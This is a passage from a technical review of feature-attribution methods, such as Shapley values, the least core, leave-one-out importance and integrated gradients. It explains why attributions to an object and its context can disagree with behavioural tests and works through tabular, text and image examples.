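Later work by Kamp and colleagues is less encouraging. Training models' attention to match the marks improved BERT's performance on new topics, but results were inconsistent across tasks and models. Marked words that were nearly enough for a correct prediction were not especially useful for training. The models have at most 160 million parameters, so the results may not hold for large language models that classify text from a prompt.

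A fair comparison should also account for other uses of the annotators' time. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) added 99,125 marked passages to 128,649 pathology reports as extra training examples. Adding more reports instead improved performance more, and the passages made the models only slightly better at picking out the evidence. Joshi and colleagues found that marking evidence was more time-efficient than labelling more texts. The two results don't contradict each other, because Joshi and colleagues measured accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, and the clinical study used its passages as extra examples rather than as targets for attribution.

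### Correlated columns in tables

In a table, two columns often contain nearly the same information, and a classifier can use either. If one belongs to the signal and the other to the context, the signal's share depends on which one the classifier happens to use.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, calculate how uneven the split can become in gradient boosting, a popular method for tables. It builds many small decision trees one after another, and each tree corrects the errors that the previous ones left. Suppose two columns are equally good predictors and have correlation *r*. If the first tree splits on column 1, it uses up the information that the columns share, and only a fraction 1 − *r*² of column 2's variance remains. Column 1 then gets 1/(2 − *r*²) of the splits and column 2 gets (1 − *r*²)/(2 − *r*²), so

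attribution of column 1 / attribution of column 2 = 1 / (1 − *r*²)

For *r* = 0.9 this is 1/0.19, or 5.26, so column 1 gets 84% of the pair's attribution and column 2 gets 16%, although the columns are equally informative.

The result assumes that attribution is proportional to the number of splits, that the columns follow a normal distribution, that the first split captures all of its column's signal, and that each tree makes only a small correction. A proof-checking program verified the algebra, but the split counts enter the proof as an assumption. Caraker and colleagues also counted splits in trained models with 100 trees and two groups of five correlated columns:

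| | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.10 | 5.26 |
| One split per tree | 1.28 | 1.99 |
| Trees of depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Trees of depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.90 |
| Trees of depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.49 |

At *r* = 0.9, the measured ratios are less than half of the 5.26 that the formula gives. With trees of depth 3, the ratio barely depends on the correlation. These models made full-sized corrections, which violates one of the formula's assumptions and may explain part of the difference. Multiplying *r*² in the formula by a fitted constant of 0.60 gives 1.95 for trees with one split, close to the measured 1.99. Caraker and colleagues call the formula an order-of-magnitude prediction, and 5.26 should not be used to correct a real model's attributions.

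The column that comes first can change with the random seed. If two columns are interchangeable, two retrained models should disagree about their order half the time, and on a breast cancer dataset one pair switched order 48% of the time. If both columns belong to the signal, the switch doesn't affect the signal's share, because their sum stays the same. If one is signal and the other context, the signal's share of the pair would switch between 0.84 and 0.16 under the formula, or between about 0.67 and 0.33 at the ratio measured for trees with one split.

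Other model types divide the credit differently. In a random forest, whose trees are trained independently, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. The lasso, a linear model with a penalty that removes columns, tends to keep one column of a correlated group and drop the rest, which then receive no credit.

Caraker and colleagues report that averaging attributions over 25 or more retrained models brings the rate of switching below 1%. But the average describes what the training procedure tends to produce. Someone who wants to know whether a particular classifier relies on the context column needs that classifier's own attribution, even if retraining would change it.

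### Leaving a column out

Leave-one-out importance is the increase in error when one removes a column and trains again without it:

importance of column *j* = error(model without *j*) − error(model with all columns)

Boosting can exaggerate the difference between correlated columns, whereas leave-one-out importance can shrink for both. Suppose an outcome equals *x*₁ + *x*₂ plus noise, where each column has variance 1 and their correlation is *r*. Removing either column raises the squared error by 1 − *r*². The increase is 1 for uncorrelated columns but only 0.19 at *r* = 0.9, although the two columns together account for a variance of 3.8. If the columns are identical, both get zero. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) point out in *Disentangled Feature Importance* that zero is the right answer for someone choosing which columns to collect, since either can replace the other. It would be wrong,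 however, to conclude from those zeros that neither column carries information about the outcome.

It also can't show what a given classifier uses, because it trains a new one. In a made-up example, the outcome equals a signal column with variance 1, and a context column copies the signal exactly. Three linear models predict the outcome perfectly.

| Weights on signal and context | Signal share | Leave-one-out importance of each column | Squared error after shuffling the context column |
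|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.00 | 0 | 2.0 |

Shuffling the context column between rows, without retraining, separates the models and agrees with the attribution share. Du and colleagues also describe an edit that replaces a column's value with one drawn from those plausible given the other columns. This avoids impossible rows, such as a three-year-old with a driving licence. But here the only plausible value is the one already there, so the edit would change nothing. The same paper shows that, for the best possible predictor under squared error, this edit gives the same importance as leaving the column out, apart from a factor of 2.

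The ImageNet-9 background gap has a direct equivalent in tables. Shuffling the context columns among all rows corresponds to pasting objects into random scenes, and shuffling them only among rows with the same label corresponds to using scenes from the object's own class. The difference in accuracy between the two shuffles estimates the effect of a mismatched context.

### What carries over from images

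Ratios have the same faults for words and columns as for pixels, such as cancelling signs and misleading averages, and they also depend on the baseline. In Koenen and Wright's simulation, one column is 1 in 40% of rows and 0 in the rest, and adds its value to the outcome. A row with a 0 gets no attribution for that column if the baseline is zero, but gets −0.4 if the baseline is the average, so the absence of a feature counts as evidence.

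The correction for region size also works for text, with the fraction of marked words replacing the object's area. It is harder to apply to tables, because the number of columns depends on how the data is stored. If a table has one signal column and one column for the customer's town, a uniform map gives the signal a share of 0.50. Programs often convert the town column into one yes-or-no column per town, and with 50 towns the signal's share drops to 0.02. Summing the scores for all the town columns and counting them as one column avoids this.

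Most of the problems caused by the layout of an image don't arise with text and tables. Words and columns have exact boundaries, so attribution doesn't spill over edges as it does with Grad-CAM's coarse grid, and there is no need to widen masks or slide them around the image. But a transformer mixes information between words as it does between image patches, so a large attention weight on "superb" in the last layer does not show that the classifier ignored the rest of the sentence.

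## How to find the cause of a disagreement

An attribution share and a behavioural test can disagree even when both are correct, because they combine the classifier's outputs differently. In the simplest case, the picture has two regions, the object O and the context C. Let *v* be the class score when only the regions in parentheses are visible and a baseline fills the rest of the picture. For that baseline, the four values *v*(none), *v*(O), *v*(C) and *v*(O, C) completely describe how the score depends on which regions are visible.

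### One credit from two tests

With two regions, the Shapley value is an average over only two orders. If the context comes first, it adds *v*(C) − *v*(none). If it comes after the object, it adds *v*(O, C) − *v*(O). So

credit of C = ½ [*v*(C) − *v*(none)] + ½ [*v*(O, C) − *v*(O)]

The first bracket is the result of a context-only test, and the second is the result of a context-removal test, both measured in score instead of accuracy. The credit is the average of the two, so different pairs of results can give the same credit. In all four of these made-up cases, the context gets a credit of 0.5.

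| Case | *v*(none) | *v*(O) | *v*(C) | *v*(O, C) | Context-only test | Cost of removing context | Credit of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each region adds half | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either region is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both regions are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Context harms the full picture | 0 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |

When each region adds half, the credit equals the result of both tests. When either region is enough, as with a clear gull over an obvious sea, removing the context doesn't lower the score. The whole score is lost if the network needs both, perhaps because it classifies a white speck as a gull only over water. Someone with only the attribution map can't distinguish these cases, so they can't predict how removing the water will affect the score.

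In the harmful case, the context alone scores 2, but adding it to the object lowers the score from 5 to 4. Its credit is still positive, so an attribution map would show it as weak evidence for the class even though removing it raises the score.

The interaction between the regions separates all four cases:

interaction = *v*(O, C) − *v*(O) − *v*(C) + *v*(none)

The interaction is the drop from removing the context minus the result of the context-only test. It is 0 when each region adds half, −1 when either region is enough, +1 when both are required, and −3 in the harmful case. The context's credit equals the drop from removing it minus half the interaction, so the two are equal only when the interaction is zero. The interaction can be calculated from the same four evaluations, so reporting it takes no extra work.

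### Context that harms the full picture

In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) call a region a contextual distractor if adding it to the rest of the image lowers the score of the class being explained, even if the predicted label stays the same. Such a region can raise the score when little else is visible but lower it once the object is in view.

Cutting the picture into more pieces can hide the harm. If a region is one player and the rest of the picture is split into *m* pieces, the Shapley value gives equal weight to every number of visible pieces from 0 to *m*. The complete picture therefore has a weight of 1/(*m* + 1), which is ½ for one piece but only 1/50 for 49.

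*Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) gives an extreme example using a made-up game. Four useful pieces add 6, 8, 12 and 14 to the score, and two distractors add 5 each. A bonus of 60 applies when all four useful pieces are visible and neither distractor is. The useful pieces alone score 100, and adding both distractors loses the bonus and cuts the score to 50.

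With six separate players, each distractor gets a Shapley credit of +3. It always adds 5, but it removes the bonus of 60 when it appears after all four useful pieces and before the other distractor. That happens in 1 of every 30 orders, which lowers its average contribution by 60/30 = 2. The two distractors therefore have a total credit of +6. If the distractors are grouped into one region and the useful pieces into another, the two-region formula gives the distractors ½ · 10 + ½ · (50 − 100) = −20. Summing attribution over small pieces can thus give a region's credit the opposite sign from treating the region as one player.

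### The least core

Nagarajan and colleagues propose the least core, another idea from game theory, as a complement to Shapley values. It looks for credits *x* that add up to the score of the whole picture and give every set of pieces at least what that set scores by itself. Usually no credits can do this, so the least core allows every set the same shortfall *ε* and makes that shortfall as small as possible:

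*x*(*S*) ≥ *v*(*S*) − *ε* for every set *S*

In the six-piece game, the useful pieces score 100 alone and the distractors score 10, but there are only 50 points to share. Together, the two sets must therefore get 60 points less than they score alone. Splitting this shortfall equally gives the smallest possible *ε*, 30, so the useful pieces get 70 and the distractors get −20.

With only two regions, the least core doesn't help with the harmful case above. The object scores 5 alone and the context scores 2, but the total to divide is 4. The least core therefore gives each region 1.5 less than it scores alone, and the context again gets +0.5. The two methods can differ here only if the picture is divided into at least three regions.

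Nagarajan and colleagues prove when a difference must appear. Let *r*ⱼ be the average effect of adding the distractor when *j* of the other *m* pieces are visible, and assume that this effect never rises as *j* grows. Then

Shapley credit − least-core credit ≥ [ (*r*₀ − *r*ₘ) + … + (*r*ₘ₋₁ − *r*ₘ) ] / (*m* + 1) − *ε*

The difference is large when the distractor helps in sparse pictures and harms in full ones. But a large *ε* can make the bound useless. In the two-region example, the bound is ½ · (2 + 1) − 1.5 = 0.

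Nagarajan and colleagues tested this on Salient ImageNet, with each picture divided into 49 patches. From the regions that workers had marked as not part of the main object, they kept those that, on average, raised the class logit when the other visible patches scored low and lowered it when those patches scored high. As controls, they used randomly placed regions that affected the logit but whose effect did not reverse this way.

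| Network | Regions | Mean Shapley credit | Mean least-core credit | Shapley credit higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 354 distractors | 2.34 | 1.26 | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Random controls | 0.61 | 0.84 | 33.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 108 distractors | 2.18 | 1.65 | 80.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | Random controls | 1.81 | 1.96 | 40.5% |

In one picture of a stove, adding the fire to a partial view lowered the stove logit from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire's Shapley credit was 3.60 and its least-core credit was 0.85.

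The controls make it unlikely that the least core gives less credit to every region. But the distractors' average least-core credit is still positive, so a least-core map would also show most of them as evidence for the class. The warning sign is the difference between the two credits, so both must be calculated. Because Nagarajan and colleagues selected regions for their change of sign, the figures don't show how common distractors are. They also used partial pictures to select the regions, while the definition of a distractor concerns the complete picture, so some of the regions may not strictly qualify.

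The least core also has practical problems. It often contains more than one possible assignment of credits, and a program has to choose one. In the six-piece game, an ordinary solver gave +5 to one distractor and −25 to the other, although the two are interchangeable. Choosing the credits with the smallest sum of squares gives −10 to each. Kera and colleagues also studied what happens when a program checks only a sample of the sets. In 60 simulated games, the smallest-squares version identified distractors with an average precision of 1.00 when it used every set, but 0.88 when it used a random tenth of them. For useful pieces, average precision fell only from 1.00 to 0.98. A picture with 49 patches has about 560 trillion sets, so any calculation on real photographs uses a far smaller fraction than a tenth.

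If someone already suspects the context, a simpler check is to plot its effect on the score against how much of the object is visible. A line that starts above zero and ends below it shows that the context is a distractor. The least core is more useful when nobody knows which region to suspect.

### A rival class gains from the new context

If a forest raises only the "landbird" logit, an attribution map for "waterbird" will correctly show nothing on the trees. To check for this, one can record both logits before and after the edit, then compute a map for the difference between them on the edited picture.

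A cue for a rival class can get positive credit for the true class. Nagarajan and colleagues trained networks to distinguish dogs, cats and birds, with a red marker on every dog picture and on 30% of the cat pictures. They chose cat pictures in which the marker's effect on the "cat" logit changed sign. In the vision transformer, the marker raised this logit by 0.92 on average when the rest of the visible picture was in the weakest fifth, and lowered it by 1.33 when it was in the strongest fifth. On average, a marker patch received a Shapley credit of +0.42 and a least-core credit of −0.22.

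The credit also depended on how much of the picture stayed visible. In the same network, the marker's credit fell by about 1.8 logits when the probability of each other patch being visible rose from 0.2 to 0.8. Two methods that hide random patches can therefore disagree about a region just because one hides more patches.

### The shortcut is inside the mask or has no location

One can check for a shortcut inside the mask, such as a cat's fur, by editing the object and leaving the context unchanged. For example, one can repaint the object's texture, or distort its shape while keeping the texture.

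Other shortcuts are not confined to any region of the image, as Viviano and colleagues suggest of their X-rays. These can be tested by changing a property across the whole image, such as by giving the scans from two hospitals the same contrast and sharpness. If accuracy changes but the object and context shares do not, dividing the image into object and context was the wrong way to describe the problem.

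### Features at the object's position contain context

Late-layer maps such as Grad-CAM's can attribute information to the gull that came from the sea. Suppose the activation at the gull's position is *o* + 0.5*c*, where *o* comes from the gull's pixels and *c* from the surroundings, and the class score equals this activation. With *o* = 4 and *c* = 2, the score is 5. A late-layer map attributes all 5 to the gull, but tracing the score back to the pixels gives the gull 4 and the sea 1. If replacing the sea with a forest changes *c* to −2, the score falls to 3, even though the late-layer map attributed none of the score to the surroundings.

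One way to check for this is to compare a late-layer map with a pixel map for the same output. A more direct way is to swap the scene, leave the gull's pixels untouched, and measure how much the activations at the gull's position change. If copying the old activations back into those positions restores the old score, the change affected the score.

### The map changed but the predictions did not

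Attribution methods that replace parts of the input also depend on how the network treats combinations that never occur in real data. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) proves this for SHAP with two features that are always equal. Changing the function only where the features differ can change the SHAP values without affecting any prediction on real data.

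A small version makes the size of the effect clear. Suppose every waterbird in the data is over water and every landbird over land, in equal numbers. The network returns +1 for the waterbirds and −1 for the landbirds. For the combinations that never occur, it returns *p* for a waterbird over land and *q* for a landbird over water. SHAP fills a hidden feature with values from the data, so for a waterbird over water the credits are

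object: ½ + (*p* − *q*)/4  context: ½ − (*p* − *q*)/4

The object gets all the credit when *p* = 1 and *q* = −1, and the context gets it all when *p* = −1 and *q* = 1. Both networks give the same label to every picture in the data.

In this example, the credits correctly describe what each network would do with a mismatched pair. They are misleading when a network responds differently to SHAP's patchwork pictures than to real photographs of mismatched pairs. This can happen by accident, because training doesn't constrain how a network responds to patchwork pictures, or because a developer deliberately trained the network to behave well on them. Günther and colleagues cite several demonstrations that a dishonest provider can manipulate attribution results in similar ways.

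Unedited photographs of objects in unusual contexts are a good check, because they have no obvious feature that would let a network distinguish them from ordinary photographs. Comparing attribution maps that use different baselines also helps. Finding the cause is harder for outsiders who can see only labels and explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves bounds on the number of queries such users need when they pool their results and look for contradictions.

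### The edited picture is unnatural

The disagreement can also come from the behavioural test, if the network reacts to the editing itself. The same-class scenes in ImageNet-9 help to control for this. Attribution that hides regions has the same weakness, because three of the four evaluations in the two-region formula use an artificial picture. If the same fill distorts the network's output in both measurements, they can agree even though both are wrong.

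### What a complete attribution can reveal

Some disagreements remain after all these checks because the map doesn't contain the information that the test measures. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are both complete and linear. When a model is a sum of functions of single features, a method that is linear in their sense gives each feature the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

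For example, suppose the input is a single pixel with value 0.8 and the baseline is 0. By completeness, the pixel's attribution must equal the output at 0.8 minus the output at 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.8 | Output just around 0.8 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | Constant | 3 |
| B | 2 | 5 | Rises steeply | 3 |
| C | 5 | 5 | Constant | 0 |

Model A has the same attribution as Model B but responds differently to a small change in the pixel, and it responds the same way as Model C but has a different attribution. Raising a pixel with a positive score therefore may not raise the output, and a pixel with a score of zero may still affect it.

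The theorem concerns someone who uses a feature's attribution to decide between two descriptions of the model near the input, such as "constant" and "rising". Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the second description when it is true, and specificity is the chance of keeping the first when that is true, each for the least favourable model. Whatever rule the person uses,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

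Tossing a coin already gives 0.5 for both.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size are. The result is about the worst case. It shows that some model in the class defeats every rule, but not whether ordinary training produces such models.

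Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether the attribution predicted the direction or size of the effect on the network's output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images.

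These experiments are weak evidence about object shares because they treated single pixels as features, and changing one pixel by 10% is very different from replacing a sea with a forest. However, the theorem also applies to groups of features, and the two-region table shows the same difficulty without requiring a rich class of models. Removing a region with a credit of 0.5 can produce a drop of −1, 0, 0.5 or 1 in the model's output.

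Attributions can still mislead when the models are restricted to a simple family. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a setting with the family *f*(*x*) = *axⁿ* − *x*, where *a* is random, in which the sign of any complete and linear attribution disagrees with the slope in 25% to 50% of cases. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) goes further, claiming that attribution to single features fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and recommends scoring groups of features instead. For the object and the context, that would mean adding a third score for the pair, which the interaction provides.

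*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) raises a different objection to Shapley values. They can rank a feature that is irrelevant to the prediction above one that is relevant, as formal feature selection defines relevance.

Günther and colleagues ask when we can learn more about a model from an explanation than from the prediction alone. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced the prediction, where complexity means the set's ability to fit random labels. Gradients are informative if they have limited size and can't change too quickly, but not if the model could be any differentiable function. Given enough data points, SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees, though not for trees of unlimited depth. They analyse tabular data and leave images to future work.

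This fits with Bilodeau and colleagues' result that a gradient can always be used to detect the effect of a sufficiently small change. A gradient can be exactly right for one picture and still be uninformative about the next. Günther and colleagues suggest publishing an explanation with a guaranteed limit on how much it varies for similar pictures. An informal version is to recompute the map on slightly shifted or brightened copies of the picture, and to distrust the map if the object share changes sharply.

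Giving up completeness avoids Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem but doesn't make a method reliable. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduces a method for language models that is neither complete nor linear, because it only compares scores with one another. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing it computes. The theorem doesn't apply to this method, but experiments are still needed to test whether its scores predict behaviour. A method can't drop the baseline and stay complete. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) points out that if a model always outputs 5, every feature would have to score zero because none has any effect, but the scores would also have to sum to 5.

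Bilodeau and colleagues' own remedy is to define the question and query the model directly. To find out whether changing a feature by up to *δ* can move the output by at least *ε*, one tries *n* random changes. If the output can't change faster than *L* times the input, this never raises a false alarm, and

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))ⁿ

With *L* = 1, *δ* = 0.05 and *ε* = 0.01, five queries are enough for a sensitivity of 0.92. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, and ten pixels need about 20,000. Behavioural tests of context avoid this growth by changing the whole region at once, but they cover only the scenes that someone thought to try.

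### One disagreement from start to finish

Suppose a network labels 97% of 400 gulls over the sea correctly, and only 14% of the attribution in its map for "waterbird" falls on the sea. Accuracy drops to 41% when the gulls appear in forests. The table gives invented average logits for the pictures needed to explain this disagreement.

| Visible | Waterbird logit | Landbird logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
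| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sea | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Forest | 0 | 4.0 | −4.0 |
| Gull | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Gull over its own sea | 5.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Gull over another sea | 5.4 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Gull over forest | 5.0 | 5.5 | −0.5 |

1. Write down what each measurement compares. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists three choices that apply here: what it means for a feature to be absent, what the reference is, and which path connects the two. In this case the map compares the sea with a blank, whereas the test compares it with a forest.

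2. Measure the effect of the editing. Pasting the gulls over another sea lowers the difference between the logits by only 0.2, so rough edges explain little of the fall.

3. Separate the classes. Between the other sea and the forest, the difference falls by 3.8. The waterbird logit accounts for 0.4 of this and the landbird logit for 3.4, so the main cause is a gain for the rival class.

4. Explain the output that decides the label, on the picture that fails. For the difference between the logits, the forest has a credit of ½ · (−4.0) + ½ · (−0.5 − 3.0) = −3.75, and the gull has +3.25. The attribution now agrees with the test. Explaining the difference on the original picture would not have been enough, because the sea's share there is still only 21%.

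5. Compare the two tests behind the credit. The forest lowers the difference by 4.0 alone and by 3.5 when the gull is present. These are close, so −3.75 is a fair summary. If the signs had been opposite, the next step would be to plot the forest's effect against the visible part of the gull.

6. Test for causes that the regions can't show. Suppose that changing the gull's texture, or the sharpness of the whole picture, moves the difference by less than 0.2. Suppose also that Grad-CAM places most of the landbird evidence on the gull. Swapping the forest for a sea, with the gull's pixels unchanged, removes that evidence, so it came from the trees and reached the gull's position inside the network.

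7. Repeat the test on unedited photographs. If the network labels 27 of 60 real gulls in woods correctly, or 45%, the result is close to the 41% on edited pictures. A result near 97% would mean that the network treats edited pictures differently, and both the forest test and the credits calculated from edited pictures would be in doubt.
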